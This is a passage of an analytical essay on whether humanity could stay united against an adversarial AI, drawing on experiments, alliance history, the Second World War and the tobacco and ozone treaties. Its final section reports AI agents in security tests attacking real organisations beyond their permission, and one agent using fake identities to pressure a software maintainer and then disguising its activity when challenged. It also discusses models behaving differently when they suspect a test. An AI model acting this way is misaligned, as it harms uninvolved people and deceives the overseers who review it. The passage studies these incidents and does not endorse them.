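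Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017) found that groups cooperated as much when they had to reach a threshold without a rival as when they competed. They argue that competition works largely because it creates a threshold, since a group gains only if it beats the other group's total (ProSocial World, 2017). Impersonal threats can also increase cooperation directly. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* found that, among 105 people in groups of three, fewer left the contributing to others when they faced the threat of electric shocks while deciding how much to give.

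People therefore probably cooperate somewhat more against an opponent, but the advantage looks modest when the incentives are the same. It is too small to settle the argument with the critics.

### The missing option

None of this section's experiments on groups facing a threat let the enemy pay a member to stop helping. Such offers could easily outweigh the extra motivation that a common enemy provides.

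A hypothetical round of De Dreu and colleagues' game shows how much difference a bribe could make. Suppose each of the three defenders spends 10 of their 20 on defense. The attackers would have to spend 31 to win the remaining 30, so they would lose 1 by attacking. Now suppose the attackers make one defender a binding promise of 12 for spending nothing. The defense drops to 20, and the defenders have 40 left to take. The attackers spend 21 on the fight and 12 on the bribe, for a profit of 7. The bribed defender ends up with 12 instead of 10, and the other two are left with nothing.

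An experiment could test whether people would resist by running the game in four versions:

1. A computer sets the strength of the attack by repeating what earlier attackers spent, and nobody makes offers.
2. Human attackers decide how much to spend, and nobody makes offers.
3. The computer sets the attack and also repeats offers that human attackers made in earlier sessions.
4. Human attackers decide how much to spend and make offers to individual defenders.

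Group size, stakes and the chance to talk would have to be the same in every version. Comparing the first two versions would measure the common-enemy effect, and comparing the second with the fourth would measure how much of that effect remains when players can be bribed. The third version would show whether people refuse money from an enemy that they would accept from a machine with no aims of its own. Landeo and Spier's buyers tended to do the reverse, but they were not defending themselves against an attack.

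Loyalty may matter more than theory predicts, since some people would be ashamed to betray their group. Laboratory evidence on leaving a group also suggests this. *Fight or flight?*, which also uses groups of three attackers and three defenders, found that defenders' willingness to take part depended on both the economic and the social costs of leaving. An adversary could lower both by paying members who leave and giving them a respectable excuse.

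### When a threat divides people

Weisel and Zultan think that a threat increases cooperation when people see it as a danger to the group, and reduces it when they see it as a danger to themselves. They tested this by rewriting the instructions for the game with two opposing groups while keeping the payoffs the same. When the instructions described a contest between the groups, conflict raised contributions among people with cooperative personalities from 33 to 55 percent, though the effect across all players was small. When the instructions described how each opponent's choice affected the player personally, conflict lowered contributions from 61 to 31 percent.

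The same pattern has been reported outside the laboratory. After the attacks of September 2001, American support for the president rose, but people with personal ties to the victims were less likely to support him. Donations generally rise across the United States after mass shootings but fall in the places where the shootings happened. These are correlations, and people in the affected places may have other reasons to give less.

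Solidarity also tends to fade. People usually help each other right after a disaster, then become disillusioned as the months pass. Support for a war often rises at the start and falls as casualties mount. The laboratory games last an hour or two, while a coalition against AI might have to hold together for years.

Fear can also turn people against the wrong target. According to Social Science Space, racist acts against people of Asian appearance spread around the world faster than COVID-19.

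Some groups have kept fighting each other even as a common enemy approached. In AD 69 and 70, rival Jewish factions fought for control of Jerusalem while a Roman army prepared to besiege it, and they burned much of the city's grain. They began to cooperate when the siege started, but by then the food was gone. Josephus, the main source, had defected to the Romans and blamed the factions for the city's fall, but the Roman historian Tacitus also mentions the burned grain. Although the factions agreed that Rome was an enemy, they disagreed about who should lead the defense, and a coalition of governments could easily have the same dispute.

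### An enemy that people find useful

The alien invaders in Reagan's question would have been strangers to everyone, but a misaligned AI might be a product that hundreds of millions of people used every day. Gilbert's argument suggests that people would react strongly to an AI that openly tried to harm them, since they readily see intentions in anything that talks. But the same tendency leads people to see good intentions in a patient, helpful system, even if it is only waiting for a chance to harm them.

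Also, the more useful AI systems are, the stronger the evidence of danger a state needs before giving them up. Suppose a state gains 10 from its AI systems, would lose 100 in a takeover, and could remove the danger by giving the systems up. It should do so if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 10 percent. If the systems improve enough to be worth 30, that threshold rises to 30 percent. Members of a coalition benefit by different amounts and estimate the risk differently, so some would treat AI as an enemy long before others did. Those that benefited most would be the most likely to refuse to give up their systems, and an adversarial AI could increase their benefits.

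People may also experience the harm from AI individually. A translator who loses work to a program faces a personal threat and, if Weisel and Zultan are right, is more likely to protect their own income than to join a common effort. A sudden attack on a whole country would be more likely to unite it.

Governments already regard some other governments as enemies. If officials in Washington see an American AI as their best protection against a Chinese one, and officials in Beijing think the reverse, the common-enemy effect will strengthen cooperation within each country and weaken it between them. The fear of a foreign AI is reasonable, since a rival government could misuse a powerful system even if the system followed its instructions exactly. A misaligned AI advising either government could therefore discourage cooperation between them just by agreeing with that fear.

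## How coalitions against adaptive adversaries have fared

Laboratory games can't reproduce the stakes of war, so political scientists have studied several thousand years of wars and alliances to see how often states united against one that was trying to dominate them all. The would-be conquerors were adaptive adversaries who could plan, bribe and lie. These records are the largest body of evidence on how coalitions do against such adversaries.

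### How scholars count balancing

States balance when they ally or arm themselves against the most threatening power. The theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that they do so in every age, so no state can dominate the others for long. Testing his claim requires a rule for what counts as balancing.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, use a strict definition of balancing. An alliance counts only if it aims to check a state that could come to dominate the whole system. In their view that is always the strongest state, even if a weaker neighbor frightens a particular country more. Spain's 1796 alliance with France, for example, would not count, because it was aimed at Britain, Spain's rival at sea, while France was the strongest land power in Europe. A country can also balance without allies, by strengthening its own forces or copying the leader's weapons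 and methods.

Scholars also disagree about whether to measure balancing by the number of countries that do it or by their strength. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, objects to simple counts. Many states sided with Napoleon, and in 1809 Austria fought him almost alone, but the choices of Austria, Britain and Russia mattered far more than those of Denmark or Saxony. Suppose a conqueror has 26 percent of a region's military strength, seven small states have 2 percent each, and three large ones have 20 percent each. If the small states all join the conqueror and the large ones all resist, seven of the ten other states have failed to balance, yet the coalition has 60 percent of the region's strength. Fiammenghi would instead ask whether the strongest state ended up less secure.

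### Europe and everywhere else

In 2005 Jack Levy and William Thompson published a study of how Europe's great powers had behaved since 1495. According to their 2007 summary in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, the great powers consistently balanced against a land power that came close to dominating the continent, but not against a leading land power that was weaker than that. So European coalitions usually formed only after the danger had become extreme.

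The pattern at sea was nearly the reverse. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances for and against the world's leading sea power over the same five centuries. Stronger leaders faced fewer and smaller coalitions. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of threat each power poses. A large army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government. A state with a large navy and a small army mostly wants trade, and other states may resent its terms but have less to fear from it. They may want its help against a neighbor with an army, or a share of the benefits of its trading system. This finding is a reason to doubt that humanity would unite against a powerful AI, since an AI that sold useful services and had no army would look more like a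 sea power than a land power until it chose to behave differently.

Outside Europe, balancing failed much more often. Kaufman and colleagues commissioned eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas before and after the Spanish arrived. In these cases, one state usually came to dominate. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common in the book's wider survey of more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). Europe was the exception in that no single power ever came to dominate it.

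One reason may be that new powers kept emerging at Europe's edges. Kaufman and colleagues describe the argument that Russia and the United States restored the balance of power when states at the center could not. If so, the European coalitions succeeded partly because they could get outside help, which would not be available to a coalition that already included every country.

The survey counts decades, so "about equally common" does not mean that coalitions succeeded half the time. An empire that wins one war and then rules for 300 years adds thirty unbalanced decades, while a group of states that defeats six would-be conquerors over 300 years adds thirty balanced ones. Coalitions would have won six of the seven contests, but the decades would split evenly. Domination is also not always a disaster for the weaker side. Korea and Vietnam lived beside a much stronger China for centuries, mostly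 sending tribute and keeping their own rulers.

The survey rules out the idea that a balance always restores itself. *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon's review of several books on the subject, concludes that scholars might at best salvage a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory.

### Why coalitions form late or not at all

A state may hope that others will do the fighting, which scholars call buck-passing, and distance encourages it. Suppose a state would lose 15 by joining a war against a conqueror, but joining would raise the chance of stopping the conqueror from 40 to 60 percent. A neighbor that would lose 100 if conquered reduces its expected loss by 20 if it joins, so it fights. A more distant state that expects to lose only 50 if the conqueror wins reduces its expected loss by 10, so it stays out. If the neighbor then falls, the conqueror can use its land and soldiers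 against the distant state, which must then fight a stronger enemy with one fewer ally.

Other states join the conqueror, for gain as well as out of fear, as Schweller (1994) stresses in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris, because Mussolini wanted a place at the peace talks. Joining is easier to justify for weak states on the conqueror's border, since mild domination may be preferable to destruction.

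States may also be unsure who the real threat is. In 201 and 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC and then Antiochus III, ruler of the Seleucid Empire, the other great power in the region. By 146 BC it controlled Greece. To counter a power they knew, the Greeks had brought in one that later ruled them. Two rival governments could make the same mistake if each turned to an AI for help against the other.

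It can be reasonable for a state to wait to learn whether a rising power is dangerous before opposing it. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on how states respond to rising powers, examines the value of delay with cases from Europe in the 1930s. Suppose a state thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a rising power is dangerous. Opposing it now would mean a loss of 20. Opposing it next year, when its intentions will be clear, would mean a loss of 60, but only if it turns out to be dangerous. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 15, so the state should wait. If waiting a year meant certain defeat by a dangerous power, with a loss of 200, the expected loss would be 50 and the state should act at once. An adversary that wants time can try to look harmless and to convince others that next year won't be too late.

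Fiammenghi suggests that a coalition has limited time to act. As a state grows stronger, it first becomes safer, because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Beyond some point, its strength alarms other states and they combine against it. If it keeps growing, it eventually becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, and the others give up and side with it.

Suppose states unite against a rival once it has 35 percent of the region's power, and the rival becomes unbeatable at 60 percent. They have ten years to form a coalition and win if the rival gains 2.5 percentage points a year, but only one year if it gains 25. That is less time than governments took to write the treaty banning land mines.

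The same disputes occur inside each state. A government that wants to match a rival's army may have to tax landowners or take power from officials, and both groups will resist. Kaufman and colleagues note that would-be conquerors can exploit these internal quarrels as well as those between states, as Qin did when it bribed its rivals' ministers. They expect such tactics to work best when one state has pulled ahead of several others, which is also when the others most need to unite.

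### How often allies keep their promises

After a coalition forms, its members still have to fight if war comes. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky examined alliances from 1816 to 1965 and found that states fought beside an ally at war only 27 percent of the time. For two decades many scholars took this as evidence that alliance promises were unreliable.

Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell pointed out in 2000 that most alliances don't oblige members to join every war. Some cover only an attack by a named country, and others require only neutrality. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, for example, Britain's NATO allies broke no promise by staying out, because the NATO treaty does not cover the South Atlantic. Leeds, Long and Mitchell read the terms of alliances formed between 1816 and 1944 and found that when a war triggered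 those terms, states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

In a 2018 article, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 with updated data, and the rate at which states kept their promises fell to 50 percent. It was 66 percent before the end of the Second World War and 22 percent afterward. States kept 78 percent of neutrality agreements and 74 percent of promises to attack together, but only 41 percent of promises to defend each other, the kind of promise a coalition against an AI would probably depend on.

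The three estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Sabrosky's figure is the chance that an ally will join the fighting, whatever it promised. The two later studies measure how often states keep their promises, and their results differ because they cover different years and classify some cases differently.

These figures don't show how reliable the average alliance is, because war tests only some alliances. Attackers usually leave a country alone if they expect its allies to fight, so the alliances in the data tend to be ones an attacker judged to be weak. This could explain part of the drop after 1945, since nobody launched a full-scale war on a NATO member's home territory in Europe, and the alliance's main promise went untested there.

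Even so, the difference between 75 and 50 percent is large for a coalition that needs every member. If a defense requires four allies and each independently has a 75 percent chance of fighting, all four will fight about 32 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance, all four will fight about 6 percent of the time.

### The alliance against Germany after 1941

The alliance that defeated Germany in the Second World War had good reason to split. Britain and the United States distrusted the Soviet Union, which had divided Poland with Germany in 1939. In July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Britain and the Soviet Union promised each other not to make a separate peace, and 26 governments made the same promise in January 1942. Prussia and Russia had made a similar promise to each other during their war against Napoleon in 1807 and broken it within three months.

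American supplies helped hold the Allied coalition together. Under the Lend-Lease program, the United States sent its allies about $50 billion in goods. About $11 billion of that went to the Soviet Union, including more than 400,000 jeeps and trucks. Most of the Soviet share arrived after the Soviet army had stopped the Germans at Stalingrad, so it probably did more to speed the Soviet advance than to prevent a Soviet collapse. The aid rewarded a member that was already fighting and gave it something to lose by leaving.

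In January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. Stalin had reason to be suspicious of his allies. They had not yet invaded France, and two months earlier they had left a French admiral who had collaborated with Germany in charge of French North Africa in return for a ceasefire. Ruling out negotiated terms was also Roosevelt's way of assuring Stalin that there would be no private bargain with Hitler. But the policy gave German propagandists an argument for fighting on, and it offered little to Germans who wanted to overthrow Hitler. Historians still argue about whether it lengthened the war.

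In April 1943, Germany announced that it had found the bodies of thousands of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, where the Soviet secret police had murdered them in 1940. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, thought the discovery would divide the Allies. When the Polish government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin broke off relations with it. Churchill privately told the Poles that the German story was probably true. The Allies could not counter the accusation by exposing it as a lie, because it was accurate. The British and American governments kept quiet in public because they needed the Soviet army, and the coalition survived by overlooking a crime against one of its own members.

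German and Soviet intermediaries also met in Stockholm in 1943. Historians disagree about whether Stalin was considering a separate peace or trying to frighten his allies into invading France. Hitler was not interested, although Japan and some of his own officials wanted him to make peace in the east. His 1941 attack on the Soviet Union had made any new promise from him hard to believe.

Hitler expected the alliance to collapse even if he conceded nothing. Before the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, he told his generals that capitalists and communists could not stay allied for long and that a few heavy blows might drive them apart. The offensive failed, and Germany lost troops it could not replace.

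German leaders made their most serious attempts to split the Allies when they had almost nothing left to offer. In March 1945 Karl Wolff, an SS general in Italy, met American intelligence officers in Switzerland to discuss surrendering the German forces in Italy. The Americans kept Soviet officers out of the talks, and Stalin accused Roosevelt of making a deal behind his back. Wolff's offer to surrender was enough to cause one of the worst quarrels between the two leaders during the war. A Soviet officer attended when the German forces in Italy finally signed.

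In late April Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered through a Swedish diplomat to surrender to the western Allies alone. Churchill and the new American president, Harry Truman, refused and informed Stalin. In May Germany's last government tried to keep fighting in the east while surrendering in the west. The American commander, Dwight Eisenhower, threatened to close his lines to German soldiers fleeing the Soviet army, and Germany surrendered on all fronts.

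The Allies had advantages that other coalitions may lack. Germany had attacked or declared war on all three main powers, which together had far more people and factories than Germany did. Germany was also unusually bad at making offers to them. The alliance broke up within about two years of its victory, so it is weak evidence that states can stay united for decades.

### Tobacco companies and the treaty against smoking

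A peacetime coalition against tobacco took much longer to form. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. The World Health Assembly, the body of member states that governs the WHO, adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003.

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so historians know more about their plans than about most adversaries' plans. One executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was the industry's product, because it was the best way to compete with the scientific evidence. An expert committee appointed by the WHO reported in 2000 that the companies had treated the WHO as one of their main enemies. They had tried to cut the budget for its tobacco work, turn other United Nations agencies against it, and persuade poor countries that tobacco control was a concern of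 rich countries. They had also funded an association of tobacco growers and used it to lobby in the name of farmers.

The tobacco companies used that argument to exploit a real disagreement. Tobacco-growing countries such as Malawi and Zimbabwe had jobs to lose, and their governments knew this without hearing it from the industry. The companies made an existing division more bitter, as packaging companies did when they encouraged environmentalists to argue about litter.

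As the treaty talks approached, three of the largest tobacco companies, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco, worked together on a voluntary code for their own advertising, published in 2001. Documents released later show that they hoped it would make governments less interested in a binding treaty. Philip Morris also said publicly that it supported sensible regulation. A cooperative opponent may be harder to organize against than a hostile one, because a coalition's moderate members can point to the opponent's offer as a reason to wait.

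The negotiators did not stop the companies from lobbying, and they weakened some clauses to win wider agreement. For example, countries whose constitutions protect advertising do not have to ban it completely. But the treaty needed only 40 ratifications to take effect, so the companies could not block it by winning over a few governments. It came into force in February 2005 and now has 183 members. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

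Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires members to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines that members agreed on in 2008, officials should meet the companies only when necessary and make those meetings public. Governments should also refuse partnerships and voluntary codes, avoid conflicts of interest, and treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others. The ozone treaty has no comparable rule, and its members worked closely with chemical companies that had substitutes to sell. Cigarette companies' profits depend on a product whose use the tobacco treaty aims to reduce, so its members had less to gain from including the industry.

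Smoking has declined since then. The WHO estimates that about one in three adults used tobacco in 2000 and about one in five did in 2022. It is less clear how much of this decline the treaty caused. In a 2017 study of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that average smoking rates fell from 24.7 percent in 2005 to 22.2 percent in 2015. Each additional treaty measure that a country adopted in full was associated with a further drop of about 1.6 percentage points. But governments may be more likely to adopt strict measures where people are already giving up smoking.

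Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2019. They found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after 2003. Adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than expected from the earlier trend, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. The companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, much as terrorists switched to other targets after airports installed metal detectors.

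The industry also kept trying to influence the treaty from inside. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris International documents that described a campaign to weaken the treaty's conferences. One aim was to get more delegates from trade, finance and farming ministries and fewer from health ministries. In 2023 a campaign group that scores governments on how well they resist the industry found interference in all 90 countries it examined. Some treaty members have their own reasons to tolerate this interference. The Chinese government, for example, owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

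### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from an early clear warning to when a coalition was strong enough to win or had agreed on binding rules. Both dates are judgments, and different choices could change some rows by several years.

| Adversary | What it did to divide or delay | Time to an effective coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, to 221 BC | False promises, bribes to ministers | Never, despite a century of alliances | Conquered all six rivals |
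| Rome in Greece, from 200 BC | Joined local wars on one side | Never | Controlled Greece by 146 BC |
| France, 1792–1815 | Separate peaces, gifts of other states' land | 21 years | Lost in 1814 and 1815 |
| Germany, from 1938 | Concessions, a pact with a likely enemy, attacks on one country at a time | Almost 4 years | Surrendered in 1945 |
| Hijackers, from 1968 | Switched to other targets and weapons | About 5 years for airport screening, while treaties had little effect | Fewer hijackings, more attacks of other kinds |
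| Makers of CFCs, from 1974 | Questioned the science, warned of lost jobs | 13 years | Production nearly ended |
| Tobacco companies, from 1950 | Spread doubt, used front groups, offered voluntary rules | 53 years | Smoking down, companies still selling |

The winning coalitions were slow, and they succeeded because their opponents could not defeat them first. Napoleonic France lost an army in Russia, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting. Ozone loss and smoking do their damage gradually, so a treaty made decades late can still prevent much of it.

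### The cases nobody remembers

A table of famous cases is biased toward coalitions that formed and won. People remember the war against Hitler partly because the coalition won, and the winners wrote most of the histories. A state that conquered its neighbors before they could form an alliance may appear in the record as an empire, with no mention of the coalition that might have stopped it.

Some successes are also missing from the historical record, because a ruler who expects a coalition may give up on conquest, leaving no war to record. Suppose that, of 30 ambitious rulers, 8 hold back because they expect a coalition, 6 fight one and lose, 6 fight one and win, and 10 conquer their neighbors before a coalition can form. Among the wars fought against coalitions, the coalition wins half the time. Counting the rulers who held back as successes raises the rate to 70 percent, but also counting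 the quick conquests as failures lowers it to 47 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it is unclear whether the record of these wars overstates or understates how well coalitions do.

People who want to show how dangerous AI could be choose cases with the opposite bias. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay written with AI assistance, gathers historical parallels for the ways a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. It includes Hernán Cortés, who used the Aztecs' discontented subjects against them, and Francisco Pizarro, who exploited a civil war among the Incas. In both cases a small force did defeat a large, divided society. But a collection of disasters would tend to leave out expeditions that failed, such as the several Spanish attempts to settle Florida before one succeeded in 1565.

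Adversaries that stay hidden may be the largest gap. Price-fixing gives a rough idea of its size, because some conspiracies are eventually discovered. In 1991 the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. At 15 percent a year, just over half would still be undiscovered after four years. The estimate uses only the conspiracies that the authorities caught, and the others may have been better hidden.

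Every adversary in the table was also a human or an organization of humans, and had human limits. Napoleon could command at only one battle at a time, so the allies attacked his marshals. Hitler depended on generals and officials, some of whom tried to kill him or surrender without him. Tobacco companies needed scientists, lawyers and lobbyists, who wrote and kept memos that a court could order the companies to hand over.

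## Which evidence carries over to AI

Every adversary in the historical record was human, so how well each case fits AI depends partly on when a coalition has to act. Governments trying to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI have to overcome rival governments and companies. If someone builds one anyway, the AI may at first be able to plan against people but be too weak to win, or run only on computers its developer controls. Later it may be strong and running where nobody can switch it off.

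| Stage | Who works against the coalition | Closest precedents | Where they fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: no AI can plan against people yet | Rival states and AI companies | Ozone, tobacco, arms control | A single holdout could undo the whole effort |
| Containment: such an AI exists but is weak or confined | The AI and people who profit from it | Terrorists, spies, secret weapons programs | The AI may improve quickly and copy itself |
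| Conflict: the AI is strong and at large | The AI and anyone who sides with it | Qin, Napoleon, Germany | The coalitions that won had more resources than their enemy |

The stages can overlap. A weak AI could help a company lobby against a treaty, and one country's secret project could reach the containment or conflict stage while other countries were still negotiating about prevention.

### How much one precedent should count

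Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity could stay united against an adversary. Learning that governments saved the ozone layer should raise that estimate only if they were more likely to succeed in a world where humanity could stay united than in one where it couldn't.

With invented numbers, say that an effort against a passive hazard succeeds with probability 0.8 if humanity could hold together against an adversary and 0.6 if it could not. The 0.6 is high because people who would split under attack can still often solve a problem that never attacks them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

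(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57 percent.

Now suppose an effort against an adversary succeeds with probability 0.7 if humanity could hold together and 0.2 if it could not. One success raises the estimated probability that humanity could hold together from 50 to 78 percent. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 3.5 here but only 1.33 for the passive hazard.

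Three successes against passive hazards raise the estimate to 70 percent only if they are independent. The ozone, smallpox and Y2K efforts all took place within about forty years, and the same few rich countries led much of the work. If all three succeeded for the same reason, the estimate should stay close to 57 percent.

With the same numbers, an effort against a passive hazard fails with probability 0.2 if humanity could hold together and 0.4 if it could not, so one failure lowers the estimate from 50 to 33 percent. One success changes the estimate by less. The malaria campaign should probably count for less than a failure against a passive hazard, because the mosquitoes evolved. One success and one failure against adversaries, such as the defeat of Napoleon and the conquests of Qin, together raise the estimate to 57 percent, the same as one success against a passive hazard.

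How people choose their cases matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose an advocate looks through ten independent struggles against adversaries and reports one that the coalition won. The advocate would almost certainly find a success if humanity could hold together, but would also find one 89 percent of the time if it couldn't. The reported success should therefore raise the estimate that humanity can hold together only to about 53 percent.

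Nobody can measure these probabilities, and people will disagree about them. But writing them down makes anyone who cites ozone estimate how often people who would split under attack would have saved the ozone layer anyway. Ozone deserves more weight if the question is whether governments could overcome rivals and companies to prevent a dangerous AI, because DuPont and its allies did resist. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the estimate would rise to 67 percent.

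### Whether prevention is like ozone

Treaty advocates can therefore reply that prevention is more like protecting the ozone layer than fighting a war. Their opponents would be companies that want profits and governments that want an advantage, and both can accept a deal. This description of the opponents seems right, but the coalition's job is quite different from the one in the ozone case.

A holdout matters more to an AI agreement than it did to the ozone agreement. A country that kept making CFCs delayed the ozone layer's recovery in proportion to how much it made. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

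It also matters what companies could sell under the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so a company with a strong current product might even welcome a rule that stopped rivals from overtaking it. Its position would be something like DuPont's. A company whose investors are paying for superintelligence would have no comparable substitute to sell.

An AI treaty would also need a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms control, climate and ozone agreements and finds none that specifies when the treaty as a whole should lapse. The ozone treaty hardly needs such a rule, because few people want CFCs back once the substitutes work, but many people would want more advanced AI as soon as it was safe. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for relaxing the limits, whatever those conditions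 are for, while other groups might try to keep the limits after they were no longer useful. So lobbying against an AI treaty might never die down the way lobbying against the ozone treaty did.

Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that length because the fastest construction of a very large data center so far took about four months, and members would want time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. Governments needed five months for the Chernobyl conventions, so the remaining members would have little time to negotiate a replacement.

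Arms control between rivals may be a better precedent than ozone. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Large ships are hard to hide, which helped. The rivals then competed in cruisers, because the treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and it was free of the limits at the end of 1936. The treaty held for about 14 years among governments that were making plans for war with each other. A similar agreement on AI could last long enough to solve important safety problems, or it could just postpone the race.

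Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in global institutions have needed a crisis. The United Nations followed the Second World War, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman treats the ozone treaty as a case of swift action, but it was swift only if we count from the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. Chesterman presents climate change as a warning, since governments still struggle to act on it even though scientists largely agree about it. Like ozone depletion, climate change is a passive hazard, so anyone who counts ozone as evidence for cooperation should count climate change as evidence against it.

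### Whether today's systems are adversaries

The comparison with ozone applies only while no AI can plan against people. Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether that is still true.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another identified the systems as real and stopped, although it continued in most reruns from earlier points in the test.

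Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the four cases, it found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

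These four models were dangerous, but they don't fit the definition of an adaptive adversary well. They were trying to finish an exercise and harmed others who were in the way.

A separate British case is harder to classify. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute ran a security challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious episode, an agent used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting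 harm.

That agent observed a reviewer and changed its plan to get past them, so for a few days it behaved as an adaptive adversary of that one person. AISI attributes the behavior to persistence with a difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The agent didn't try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's other systems. Nothing in the report suggests that it was working against human control in general.

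The models may have thought that the people they targeted were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, examined this in simulated versions of the British test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully excuse the behavior.

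Good behavior in tests is also becoming harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its newest model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

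On this evidence, AI in late 2026 was near the end of the prevention stage. Some systems could already deceive people and adapt to resistance over a few days, but neither investigation found a system with a lasting plan to defeat the people who might shut it down.

### What governments and companies did next

AISI disclosed its case on 4 August 2026. Less than eight weeks later, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two governments also agreed to speed up work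 on military crisis communications. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the agreement, since the two countries had other reasons to talk.

A working channel between governments would help against an adversary that tried to make one of them look guilty of an attack. If an AI running on American computers damaged a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to believe the message and be sure that the AI hadn't sent it.

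Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterward, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. That week Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

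These steps are real, but they are easy to take because neither government has to give up an advantage. Two rivals would probably set up an incident channel whether or not they could keep cooperating under attack. If the probability of setting one up is 0.8 for rivals that could and 0.7 for rivals that could not, the channel raises a 50 percent estimate that they could to only 53 percent. A limit on training that each country let the other inspect would be much stronger evidence.

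Such a limit existed only in proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen of the chips they use as a standard cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many ordinary companies and universities. They write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

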